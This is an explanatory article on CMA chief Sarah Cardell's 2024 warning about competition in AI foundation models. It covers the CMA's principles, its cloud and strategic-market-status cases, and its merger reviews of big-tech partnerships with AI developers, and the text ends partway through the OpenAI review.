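# Sarah Cardell's 2024 warning of "real concerns" about competition in AI foundation models

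## What Cardell said in Washington and where the quotation comes from

On 11 April 2024 Sarah Cardell, chief executive of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), told a conference of antitrust lawyers in Washington DC that her agency had "real concerns" about the markets for AI foundation models. The CMA enforces the UK's competition law and much of its consumer law. A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks and build into many products. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both run on such models. Cardell worried that a few technology companies with power over search, phones, office software and cloud computing could shape this new market to suit themselves. The CMA published the reasoning behind her speech the same day in *AI Foundation Models* (2024), a 24-page update paper.

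Cardell spoke at the American Bar Association's 72nd Antitrust Law Spring Meeting, which drew over 4,100 people. Crofts (2024), in *Hot takes from the ABA's 2024 Antitrust Spring Meeting*, called it the largest in the event's history and named AI as its standout theme. Cardell took part in the keynote session, the Chair's Showcase. The CMA's website describes the session as being about foundation models. The conference agenda, which a Mexican telecoms commissioner attached to his trip report (Camacho Castillo (2024), in *Informe que presenta el Comisionado Ramiro Camacho Castillo respecto a su participación*), gives its title as "Hope or Horror: The Big AI Debate". A federal judge presided, and the other speakers included the law professor Tim Wu and Chris Lewis, head of the advocacy group Public Knowledge. They debated whether existing antitrust and consumer law could cope with AI. According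 to Lent and Schwartz (2024), in *ABA’s 2024 Antitrust Spring Meeting*, one panellist wanted a new expert agency for AI because the existing agencies could not keep up with the technology. Cardell took a more conventional position and planned to use the powers the CMA already had, plus some that Parliament was about to give it.

### The review behind the speech

The CMA had been studying foundation models for almost a year when Cardell spoke in Washington. In March 2023 the UK government asked its regulators to think about how they could support AI innovation, and on 4 May the CMA opened an initial review. *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the CMA's case page for the review, gives the purpose as creating "an early understanding" of the market. CMA staff engaged with more than 70 developers, business users, consumer groups and academics, and the CMA published a report on 18 September 2023. The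 review did not cover copyright, online safety, data protection or security.

The report proposed a set of principles for firms to follow. Cardell listed six of them in Washington:

- access: developers can go on getting the inputs they need
- diversity: a range of models and model types survives
- choice: businesses and consumers have enough options to decide how they use models
- fair dealing: firms do not engage in anti-competitive bundling or tying (selling one product only together with another) or favour their own products unfairly
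- transparency: users know the risks and limitations of a model
- accountability: developers and deployers answer for what their models produce

The CMA originally proposed seven principles. Its September 2023 press release, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, also listed "flexibility", meaning the freedom to switch between models or use several at once. After consultation, the CMA folded flexibility into choice. JD Supra's *The UK’s CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024) did not regard this change as substantive. The principles are not binding. The CMA "urged" firms to align their business practices with them, but it needed a separate legal basis for any enforcement.

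In the September press release, Cardell was already warning of a "real risk" that AI would be "dominated by a few players who exert market power", and she said the CMA was ready to intervene where necessary. So the curiosity she later recalled dates from May 2023, when the work began. Between September and April, her concern grew stronger and she became more willing to name the firms and the mechanisms.

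### The speech

Cardell began by saying that foundation models could raise productivity "massively" and bring products that nobody had yet imagined. She said they might also help start-ups disrupt the positions of today's large digital firms, which was part of why she wanted to keep the market open.

She then reported "a marked increase in our concerns" since September, because a few firms that already held market power in other digital markets had a growing presence across the foundation model value chain. That chain runs from inputs such as computing power, through model building, to the products customers use. If those firms came to shape the new markets, she said, the result could be less choice, lower quality and higher prices.

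Cardell then said the CMA was "determined to apply the lessons of history". She asked whether competition authorities could or should have foreseen the digital transformation of the previous 10 to 15 years, moved faster against the threats from large platforms, and realised sooner that they needed to adapt their tools. "With the benefit of hindsight," she said, "I think the answer is almost certainly 'yes'." She said digital markets had shown winner-take-all dynamics, and that some of the winners had then used their core market power to obstruct smaller rivals.

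Much of the case for acting early rests on that comparison, which is open to question. A few firms came to dominate search and social media partly because of network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join it) and because they held more data than anyone else. The CMA accepted in its update paper that such features "may not be present in all" products built on foundation models, but thought they were already present in some areas where firms were deploying the models. Cardell herself called the outcome uncertain, and her argument was about the harm that waiting to find out could do.

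To show how far the incumbents already reached, she put up a chart of five firms. The CMA labelled it illustrative and incomplete.

| Level of the value chain | Firms on the chart |
|---|---|
| Computing power | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Data | Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| Model development | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| Partnerships and agreements | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Model release | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
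| Search | Google, Microsoft |
| Social media | Meta |
| Mobile ecosystems | Apple, Google |
| PC operating systems and productivity software | Apple, Google, Microsoft |

Google appears in eight of the nine rows and Microsoft in seven. Cardell argued that firms in that position may be able to steer the market because they control both the inputs and the routes to customers. She added that they may also have an incentive to do so, because AI could disrupt the businesses they already dominate.

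She then named three linked risks. Firms that control critical inputs may restrict access to them to shield themselves from competition. Powerful incumbents could use their positions in consumer or business markets to distort the choice of AI services. Partnerships among key players could also reinforce existing market power. She illustrated this third risk with a "web" of more than 90 deals involving the five firms and the chipmaker Nvidia.

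She also named three legal tools. The first was the market investigation, in which an independent group drawn from the CMA's panel of experts studies how a whole market is working and can impose remedies even if no firm has broken the law. One on cloud services was already under way. The second was merger control, which lets the CMA review a deal and block or unwind it if it may reduce competition. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review Into AI Foundation Models* (2024) pointed out that this power extends to deals that give one company only "material influence" over another's policy, which can fall well short of control. The third was the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, then in Parliament and enacted the following month. It lets the CMA designate a very powerful firm as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity and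 set rules for its conduct there. Cardell said the CMA had not made even provisional decisions about where to use the new regime first.

### Where the "real concerns" line comes from

The sentence that most of the coverage picked up comes near the start of Cardell's answer to the second of two questions that followed her opening remarks. The CMA published the remarks and both answers on its website as *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair’s Showcase*. The questioner had asked whether her conclusion was that there was "a real risk to competition", and what she made of consumer protection, safety and security. Cardell replied that, on what the CMA then knew, the risks were real, and then contrasted curiosity with concern. The line does not appear in the update paper, where the CMA used the flatter phrase "We are concerned".

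Several versions of the quotation circulate. All of them move from "curious" to "real concerns", but they differ in how they open and in what follows the word "Now".

| Version | Opening words | Between "Now" and "we have real concerns" |
|---|---|---|
| Cardell, speech page | "I think it's fair to say that when we started" | "with a deeper understanding and watching developments very closely" |
| CMA press release, main text | "When we started" | "with a deeper understanding and having watched developments very closely" |
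| CMA press release, headline points | "When we started" | nothing |
| Cleary Gottlieb | "When we first started" | as in the main text of the press release |

Editing by the press office probably explains most of this. The quotation in the main text of the CMA's press release is a composite. It opens with the "real concerns" line from Cardell's second answer, continues with a sentence about harnessing an "immensely exciting technology" from the end of her opening remarks, and then returns to the second answer for a promise to use all the CMA's legal powers. It also changes "now and in the near future" to "now and in the future". Elsewhere in the release, the CMA cut the middle of her sentence about merger review without marking the omission. Given these changes, the removal of "I think it's fair to say" and the tidier "having watched" look like ordinary polishing.

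Cleary Gottlieb's footnote cites the speech page, but its wording follows the press release and adds the word "first", which appears in neither CMA text. The speech page shows no revision since 11 April 2024, so a copying error is the most likely explanation. The trade press mostly worked from the press release too. Interface's *UK watchdog highlights real concerns over AI models including Chat-GPT* (2024) presented the shortest version as what she said at the meeting, and ITPro's headline, *UK competition watchdog says it has “very real concerns”*, added "very" inside the quotation marks.

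Her exact words in the room are harder to establish. The CMA presents its text as remarks "delivered during" the meeting and does not call it a transcript. TechRadar Pro's *Competition under threat as cloud giants selectively invest in startups, watchdog says* described the speech as recorded through speaker's notes. That is weak evidence by itself, but the text does look prepared, since the questions have no named speaker and the answers refer to charts and share whole sentences with the update paper. The speech page is still the best version to quote because it is the fullest and includes the question that prompted the line. The headline version changes the meaning slightly by leaving out her reason for the change of view, that the CMA had come to understand the market better.

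### What the warning did and did not claim

Cardell did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. She came closest when she said that some partnerships "may even have been structured" to stay outside the merger rules, but structuring a deal that way is not itself an offence. She said in the same passage that other arrangements might raise no competition concerns, and that each needed assessing on its own facts.

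Cardell also worded her three risks as predictions, using "may" and "could", but some summaries dropped that wording. Cooley's *UK Antitrust Enforcer Outlines Growing Concerns for AI Foundation Model Markets* (2024), a law firm note, reported a concern that competition in AI "is not working as it should", in the present tense. The CMA itself described the present fairly favourably. In the update paper, it wrote of rapid innovation so far, with several developers "competing intensely" for investment and talent, and counted over 120 new models in about six months, though it doubted whether that competition would last.

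Cardell also said she wanted to be "crystal clear" that the large firms had resources and expertise to offer, and that some had driven innovation in the field themselves. She said partnerships with them might be "an essential ingredient for the success of independent developers". But she objected to a future in which those firms faced no serious competition, from challengers or from each other.

Cardell said little about consumer protection, which is within the CMA's remit, because she was short of time. The CMA wrote more about it in the update paper, warning that firms could deliberately use AI for subscription traps, hidden advertising or fake reviews, or could mislead customers by accident when a model makes things up. It was troubled that some businesses had already argued that they were not responsible for the output of AI tools on their own websites. The bill then in Parliament would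 let the CMA enforce consumer law directly, with penalties of up to 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover.

The Guardian's headline *UK has real concerns about AI risks, says competition regulator* (2024) referred to risks to competition, though a reader who saw only the headline could easily think it meant risks to safety. Cardell said safety and security were outside the CMA's "direct remit", but she did discuss how they relate to competition. She said that when an AI system goes wrong it can spread harm on an industrial scale, and that having several different models in use, with proper safeguards, would help limit the damage. She also welcomed the safety standards emerging around the world, but noted that the largest technology companies were heavily involved in writing them and said she did not want the standards to become "a blocker for innovators and challengers". The CMA's update paper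 explained that rules keep smaller firms out if they are so burdensome that only larger ones can comply. The CMA did not oppose safety rules for this reason, and thought well-targeted ones could help competition by giving customers more confidence in the products.

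## The first two risks: control of inputs and of routes to customers

To compete, a company that builds its own foundation model needs computing power, data and expert staff to make the model, and then a way to reach people who already do most of their work and searching in another company's software. Cardell thought a few incumbents could obstruct a rival at both points. The CMA set out the reasoning in its update paper, and by late 2026 it had pursued cases in most of the markets it named there.

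### Ability and incentive

The CMA asked whether the incumbents could restrict competition in AI and whether they would gain by doing so. On the first question, it pointed to the shortage of AI accelerator chips, the specialised processors used to train models. Lead times were long, and only a handful of firms could rely on their own computing power. Most developers rented it from cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which also built models. Skilled people were scarce too. The CMA cited press reports that OpenAI had offered Google researchers up to $10 million a year, and that Google had responded with stock worth millions. A developer without a rich partner would struggle to match such offers.

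The incentive is less obvious, because a cloud provider that turns away a model developer loses a large customer, and the developer may go to another cloud. The CMA said an incumbent might still restrict access to keep a competing model off the market, or to protect an older business, such as search or office software, from products that others could build on that model. Protecting the older business seems the stronger motive, since the profits at stake could far exceed the revenue from renting computing to a start-up. But the update paper did not estimate that trade-off or give an example of an incumbent refusing to supply a developer.

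On routes to customers, the CMA worried about pre-installation, technical bundling and compatibility. Microsoft had already built Copilot into Office, Windows and Bing, and Google was putting its own models into search and its Workspace office suite. The CMA accepted that customers could benefit from this, but feared that they would also stop looking at alternatives, or that alternatives would work less well inside the same products. In a footnote, it added that the cloud firms' model marketplaces, such as Amazon's Bedrock, could become another way to control distribution.

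Data connects control of inputs with control of routes to customers. Suppose a firm gets exclusive or favourable access to a leading model and uses it to improve a product that generates a lot of data, such as a search engine. More people use the better product, so the firm collects more data. It can then train or refine better models, which improve the product again. A rival denied that access falls further behind each time the cycle repeats.

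Both risks could affect a small company selling a cheaper alternative to Microsoft Office. Its customers now expect an assistant that can draft documents and summarise meetings, so it needs a leading model. Building one may mean renting processors from Microsoft's cloud and bidding against Microsoft for engineers. If the company buys access instead, the best model may belong to a partner of Microsoft. In 2024 Microsoft's Azure cloud was the only outside platform offering OpenAI's models. Even with a good model, the company must persuade customers to leave Word, where Copilot already sits next to the document. Those customers would also have to move files, email and logins that all work together, while Microsoft would keep learning from everyone who stayed.

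The example holds only if there is no good substitute for the model that Microsoft's partner controls. If other developers sell models of similar quality, the company can buy from one of them, and the remaining obstacle is reaching customers. Some firms have complained about that obstacle. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) told the CMA that Microsoft's office applications, operating systems, identity tools, cloud and AI services operate together for business customers, and asked it to examine the AI built into them as part of one system.

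The CMA thought the harm would be worse in markets that "tip", where business gathers around one provider or a few until a newcomer cannot break in even with better technology. It named three conditions that make this more likely:

- high returns to scale in data, so that the provider with the most users keeps improving faster than the rest
- a high level of personalisation, because an assistant that has learned somebody's habits is costly to give up
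- network effects, as when colleagues need the same tool in order to work together

Some of the CMA's own evidence weakened the data argument, because developers were also licensing material from publishers and online forums and training models on synthetic data generated by other models.

### The evidence in 2024

Cardell's chart showed Google and Microsoft at almost every level of the value chain, but a firm can be present in a market without having much power there. The CMA's other figures showed a busy field. It cited over 120 new models from a count by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which listed over 330 in all, so more than a third were about six months old or younger. OpenAI's GPT-4 still had the best reputation, but Google and Anthropic said their new models matched or beat it on some tests. Mistral, Cohere and Google had all released open models, which other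 developers can download and adapt.

The number of models is a weak measure of competition, because it gives a small specialist model the same weight as GPT-4 and doesn't show who uses either. The evidence on chips was also mixed. Nvidia remained the lead supplier, and the CMA saw signs of diversification because Intel, AMD, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had all released or announced AI chips. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google were the cloud providers the CMA was already worried about. A developer that moved from Nvidia's chips to Amazon's would depend on Amazon for both the chips and the data centre.

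### Inputs: the cloud investigation

The CMA said in April 2024 that it would examine competition in AI accelerator chips in the next phase of its foundation models review. It was already investigating cloud services. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the inquiry group's report of 31 July, concluded that competition was not working well in a market where UK customers spent £10.5 billion in 2024. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each supplied 30–40% of basic cloud infrastructure across the UK and the European Economic Area, compared with 5–10% for Google. Both leaders had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year, partly because of egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out.

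The group had less to say about harm to AI developers. It found that Microsoft, AWS and Google were strong in renting out accelerated computing, the kind that runs on AI chips, and that other providers were much weaker. It also found that AI had "yet to materially alter" competition in the cloud, though it expected AI to matter more over time. The group was examining how AI would affect competition between cloud providers, whereas Cardell had warned that cloud providers would use their position to limit competition in AI. The group did find that two firms had market power over an important input, but in the summary of its decision it reported no case of either withholding computing power from a model developer.

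The group did find a similar mechanism in ordinary business software. AWS and Google need to license Microsoft products such as Windows Server to serve some of their cloud customers. For some products, Microsoft charged them more than it charged some of its own cloud customers. The group concluded that this weakened AWS and Google, Microsoft's two main cloud rivals. Microsoft rejects the finding and says its licence fees are a very small fraction of what AWS and Google earn from the cloud. If the group was right, Microsoft had the ability and the incentive to put rivals at a disadvantage through an input they needed. That would make Cardell's prediction about AI more credible, though it wouldn't prove it.

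The group recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigations into whether AWS and Microsoft had strategic market status (SMS) in cloud services. In the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March, the board instead welcomed voluntary steps by both companies. They would waive egress fees for at least 180 days for UK customers who were switching, charge less for moving data between clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The board argued that this would bring results faster, and it kept the option of formal action. It also decided to investigate Microsoft's business software, partly because it had seen no material progress on licensing.

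*CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, pointed out the gap between the group's recommendation and the board's choice. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* noted that the cloud commitments were non-binding and that Amazon faced no SMS investigation. On 16 October 2026 the CMA published a progress update, described in its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), and said that the two companies could do more to improve choice. On 19 November it asked cloud developers for evidence on the systems that control who may use an application, and on Kubernetes, a tool for running applications across many machines. Sixteen months after the inquiry group reported, the CMA had set no binding rules for either company's cloud business.

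The board also explained its turn to software by citing the government's view that the UK could not "own the AI stack", especially the most expensive layers such as computing, and would do better to compete in AI applications. If a regulator accepts this view, its more useful task is to make sure that British firms can get their applications to customers.

### Routes to market: phones, search and office software

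In April 2024 the CMA named mobile ecosystems, search and productivity software as routes to market that it might examine under its new powers. It has since taken up all three. Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the CMA confirmed its designations of Apple and Google for their mobile platforms in October 2025. It has also designated Google for general search.

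To designate a firm, the CMA must show that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity, looking at least five years ahead, and a position of strategic significance there. It does not have to show that the firm has done anything wrong. It can also impose a conduct requirement without evidence of past harm, because Parliament allowed it to use these requirements to prevent harm. This fits Cardell's argument for acting early, but it also means that a designation is poor evidence that her prediction has come true.

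| Firm and activity | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google, general search | Designation in force; three conduct requirements since June 2026; consultation on a fourth, covering user choice |
| Google, mobile platform | Designation in October 2025; voluntary commitments on apps; consultation on steering |
| Apple, mobile platform | Designation in October 2025; voluntary commitments on apps; consultations on steering and contactless payments |
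| Microsoft, business software | Proposed designation on 16 October 2026; final decision due by 13 February 2027 |
| AWS and Microsoft, cloud services | No SMS investigation; voluntary steps under review |

Most of the mobile work concerns older disputes about app stores, such as whether developers can direct users to offers outside the store ("steering"). In its overview of these cases, *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*, the CMA promises to watch how AI spreads on phones and to consider whether it needs to act. One commitment could already help AI developers. Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* explains that Apple agreed to consider fairly any developer's request for access to features of its operating systems. An independent assistant would need that kind of access to do what Apple's own assistant does on an iPhone.

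The CMA has come closest to a rule about AI distribution in search. In September 2026 it proposed that Google show UK users a choice of search services when they first use an Android phone or open the Chrome browser, and again every year. AI assistants such as ChatGPT could appear on the list, because people increasingly use them to search. Koopman (2026) reported in *AI rivals not guaranteed spot on Google search screens under UK plans* that no assistant was sure of a place, and that the CMA was still consulting on technical and security conditions. Strict conditions could keep out the small providers that most need a route to customers.

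Microsoft (2026), one of the firms on Cardell's chart, supported action against Google in its February response to the search consultation. It argued that Google's default and distribution deals on browsers and phones reinforced Google's dominance and stopped rivals from gaining scale, which is essentially Cardell's argument about routes to market.

Three months later the CMA applied the argument to Microsoft. Its *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) estimated that more than 20 million people in the UK relied on Microsoft's software at work. The CMA included the Copilot features in Word, Excel and Outlook in the investigation, and asked how many of Microsoft's other AI products it should include. It planned to look at bundling, default settings and whether rival products could connect to Microsoft's on fair terms. It also noted, as it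 had when discussing personalisation in 2024, that AI features may learn from use and become more valuable the longer a customer keeps them, which could make customers less likely to switch away from a default.

On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, listed five product areas: productivity suites, PC operating systems, server operating systems, databases and security software. The CMA attributed Microsoft's strength to the barriers customers face when switching. It had not yet decided whether rivals could compete fairly with Copilot, and planned to gather more evidence. The consultation has closed, and the CMA published the responses on 2 December (*Proposed decision*, 2026). Opinion at the earlier stage had leaned towards designation, with 25 organisations in favour, according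 to Adshead (2026) in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*.

Microsoft opposes it. In a June submission, Microsoft (2026) argued that AI was intensifying competition because small teams could now build tools that challenged established products. It pointed out that ChatGPT had reached 900 million weekly users and Google's Gemini over 900 million monthly users, and said no firm could have entrenched power in a market changing so fast. It described Copilot as an optional paid extra and said customers could connect AI tools from Google, Anthropic and others through the same interfaces Microsoft used. After the October proposal, Ingham quoted a Microsoft spokesperson as saying all the company's products were "open and interoperable".

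The user figures are Microsoft's best evidence. ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people without OpenAI owning a phone operating system, a widely used browser or an office suite, so incumbents do not control every route to customers. The figures are weaker evidence that an employer using Microsoft 365 can replace Copilot with a product that works as well with the same files and email. Gemini's growth could also count against Microsoft's case, because Google owns several of the main routes to customers.

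Microsoft's consumer plans have also prompted a dispute over how optional Copilot is. In July the CMA opened a separate consumer-law inquiry into how Microsoft marketed its personal and family plans after adding Copilot to them. According to Reuters' *UK regulator investigates whether Microsoft misled personal and family customers*, the CMA wanted to know whether Microsoft had misled customers into overpaying. The inquiry does not contradict Microsoft's description of its business plans, because it concerns different plans.

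### The market in late 2026

The firms on Cardell's chart have not come to dominate the market for the models themselves. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), an independent tester, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Anthropic's main competitors at the top are OpenAI and Google. Of the three, only Google was on the chart, though Anthropic and OpenAI have close ties to other firms on it through deals for funding and computing power.

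Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also close behind. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and the best American one by about six. The company with the rival office suite is therefore better off than the CMA feared in 2024. If every leading developer refused to deal with it, it could still offer customers a model only a few months behind the best. That would weaken an incumbent's reason to withhold a model. However, Amazon makes the best American open-weight model, Ergo, and the office-suite company would still need to rent computers to run whichever model it chose.

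Concentration is much easier to see in computing power. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026) reported capital spending plans for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. These are company-wide totals, but they add up to as much as $740 billion, and few independent developers could match even a small part of that. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft also rent computing to the developers they compete with.

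Microsoft sees the boom as a sign of healthy competition. In its June submission, it said worldwide cloud revenue had grown 35% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, with AWS growing 28% and Google Cloud 63%. It also named specialists, such as CoreWeave, that had won significant business. Those growth rates imply that AWS was losing share and Google was gaining it quickly, so the largest providers appear to be competing. Such rivalry, which Cardell had also asked for, gives a developer some protection if one provider refuses to serve it, but would give much less if Microsoft, AWS and Google all saw that developer as a threat.

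## The third risk: partnerships, and what the merger reviews found

The third risk Cardell described was that a large technology firm could hold back a rival model developer while still serving it. The firm can become the developer's investor, main supplier of computing power and distributor, and so gain a say in its plans without buying it. The CMA examined five such deals between 2023 and 2025 and blocked none, mostly because it found that UK merger law did not apply.

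Cardell described a web of more than 90 deals, and the CMA mapped those that tied Nvidia and the five firms on her chart to model developers. Some gave developers money, and others gave them computing power, data or a place on a cloud platform, sometimes on exclusive or priority terms. The CMA thought the six firms could have significant leverage in negotiations because developers needed these things. It feared that an incumbent might use a deal to "quash competitive threats", even before anyone knew whether the threats were real.

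The count is only a rough guide to the problem, since it gives a €15 million investment the same weight as one of over $13 billion. The CMA also listed four features that would make it worry more about a particular partnership:

- either partner already has power over an input that developers need
- the models are highly capable, with significant future potential
- either partner already has power in a market where firms use the models or could use them
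- either partner gains influence over how the other develops or deploys models, particularly if they exchange information and their incentives can align

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI arguably had all four.

Cardell accepted that merger law might not cover every harmful deal, and she wanted to use merger reviews partly to find out whether it did. She said some arrangements were "quite complex and opaque", and that the CMA might not understand them well enough without its merger powers. She also hoped the reviews would make it clearer to companies which deals counted as mergers.

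### When a partnership counts as a merger

The CMA can review a deal only if it creates a "relevant merger situation". First, two businesses must "cease to be distinct", meaning they come under common ownership or control. Second, under the rules that applied in 2024, either the target must have had UK turnover above £70 million, or the two businesses together must have supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK and the deal must have increased their share. The CMA also has a four-month time limit, which normally runs from the date the deal took effect or became known, whichever is later.

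Control has three levels. The highest is full legal control, through a controlling interest. Next is de facto control, where a company can determine another's commercial policy without a controlling interest. The lowest is material influence, where it can significantly affect that policy but cannot dictate it. An investor might get material influence from its votes or a board seat, and a supplier or lender might get it from the other business's dependence. Moving up a level can also count as a merger, as Macfarlanes explained in a note on the OpenAI review.

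If a deal meets these conditions, the CMA then assesses whether it may substantially lessen competition. Only one of the five reviews reached this stage.

| Deal | Decision | Did it count as a merger? | Main reason for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No | Microsoft had no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Yes, and the CMA cleared it | Inflection was a weak competitor |
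| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | No | UK turnover and share of supply were too low |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No | Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | No | Microsoft's influence had not become control |

### Mistral: a small stake and a new test

Thirteen days after Cardell's speech, the CMA invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, a French developer then a year old (*Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry*, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the CMA had also opened initial inquiries into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's investment in Anthropic. The Mistral case ended within a month.

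The Mistral partnership was an easy case. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) put Microsoft's investment at €15 million in bonds convertible into less than 1% of Mistral's shares. Nvidia had invested more in the same funding round. Microsoft had no board seat and no special voting or veto rights. Mistral had agreed to use Microsoft's cloud and to offer its main commercial models there, but it bought most of its computing elsewhere and sold its models through other platforms, including Amazon's.

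The CMA used the case to explain when a supply contract could amount to material influence. It would ask whether the contract made the developer so dependent on a cloud provider that the provider could influence the developer's commercial policy. An exclusive contract that locked the developer in would suggest such influence, as would terms restricting how it could sell its own technology. The law firm Weil saw the AI cases as a chance for the CMA to consider contracts as a source of material influence, after several years of testing the concept on minority shareholdings. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* objected that the test was vague enough to cast suspicion on almost any investment by a large technology company in an AI developer.

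### Inflection: hiring a team as a merger

In Washington Cardell had also warned about hiring deals with an outcome "similar to a full-scale acquisition of a company". She did not name one, but Microsoft had announced an obvious candidate three weeks earlier, on 19 March 2024, when it said it had hired several employees of Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi. The CMA understood that they made up almost the whole team. They included two co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, who became chief executive and chief scientist of a new division, Microsoft AI.

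Microsoft did not buy Inflection, which carried on as a separate company. But the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) listed four agreements that came with the job offers. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. It also paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. It increased Inflection's credit line and agreed to lend some of the former employees back for technical support during a transition period. Microsoft said buying the whole company made no sense because it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent".

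The first legal question was whether Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise". In merger law, an enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business, and it need not be a separate company. The CMA asked whether the acquisition allowed Inflection's earlier work to continue. It reasoned that AI models and chatbots go out of date quickly without constant development, so the development team is the core of the business. Microsoft had the team and a licence to use what it had built, and the former Inflection staff could continue their plans for consumer products inside Microsoft. The CMA concluded that two enterprises had ceased to be distinct. It added that hiring a team with the relevant know-how might be enough even if the buyer took nothing else.

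The CMA then had to show that the deal was big enough to review. It looked at UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 and found that Microsoft and the Inflection business together had more than 25%. It counted ChatGPT as one of Microsoft's products, on the grounds that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. ChatGPT probably took the combined share past 25%, because it was by far the best-known chatbot. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, added no more than five percentage points, but the law requires only that the deal increase the share.

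So the CMA had jurisdiction, but it found no realistic prospect that competition would suffer. Pi was about as capable as many of its competitors and stood out for its emotional intelligence, but it had a very small share of visits and had struggled to keep its users. Rivals did not see its special features as much of a threat and could copy them if customers came to value them. Inflection's plan to sell models to businesses was at an early stage, and none of the potential customers that had engaged with the offer could name a feature that made it more attractive than its established rivals. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, said in ITPro's *Microsoft swerves anti-trust probe over Inflection AI ‘arrangements’* that Inflection was "not a strong competitor" to Copilot or ChatGPT.

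The clearance therefore depended on Inflection's prospects, and the CMA could reach a different decision if an incumbent hired the core team of a stronger developer. The CMA would find it harder to catch a firm that hired the same people a few at a time, without a licence or a payment to investors. Cardell also worried about this. She said that businesses were free to compete for staff, but that it would be damaging if challengers could no longer hire and keep the few people able to build these models.

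### Anthropic: two investors and two reasons

Amazon's deal with Anthropic was much larger than Microsoft's with Mistral. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon invested $4 billion, convertible into non-voting shares, in two instalments in September 2023 and March 2024. Amazon Web Services became Anthropic's primary cloud provider, and Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's AI chips, help develop later versions and offer future models on Amazon's Bedrock platform. Amazon could also advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* adds that Amazon had the right to hear first if control of Anthropic might change hands, so that it could make a counteroffer.

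The CMA said that supply contracts and consultation rights like these could, in principle, contribute to material influence. But it never decided whether Amazon had such influence over Anthropic, because the deal did not meet the size thresholds for a merger review. Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, one of the leading developers, but Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million. The CMA also tried several ways of measuring the two companies' combined share of supply, and none reached 25%. Turnover is a poor guide to the importance of a young developer, since most of its value lies in models and customers it does not have yet.

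Google also invested in Anthropic, through non-voting shares and convertible loans. It supplied computing power and distributed Anthropic's models on its cloud, both on a non-exclusive basis. Some of its rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the agency learned of these rights only on 18 April 2024, during its Amazon inquiry. Cardell had called such arrangements opaque a week earlier, and the CMA's late discovery supports her description.

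This time the CMA did decide the question of influence. Google had no votes and no board seat, and other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon, sold its models through several channels and raised money from a range of investors. To the CMA, Anthropic appeared to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company. The CMA found a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic in internal documents, but most of it was technical, and there was no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests. An Anthropic spokesperson told the East Anglian Daily Times that it was "an independent company".

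The evidence that Google lacked influence over Anthropic is fairly strong, because the CMA had read the companies' internal documents as well as their contracts. The evidence is less reassuring about Amazon. One reason Anthropic did not depend on Google was that Amazon was its primary cloud provider, and the CMA had left open how much influence Amazon had. Anthropic could use each supplier as leverage in bargaining with the other, but both were on Cardell's chart and both built competing models.

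### OpenAI: strong influence, but not control

The OpenAI review took almost 15 months. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power and held an exclusive licence to most of its intellectual property. The CMA said in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, and Microsoft agreed. The admission had little consequence for Microsoft, because it was far too late for the CMA to review the original deal. Officials had not thought it worth investigating in 2019, when OpenAI had no commercial products in the UK. They looked again in February 2023, after a further $10 billion investment, and decided that Microsoft's level of control had not changed.

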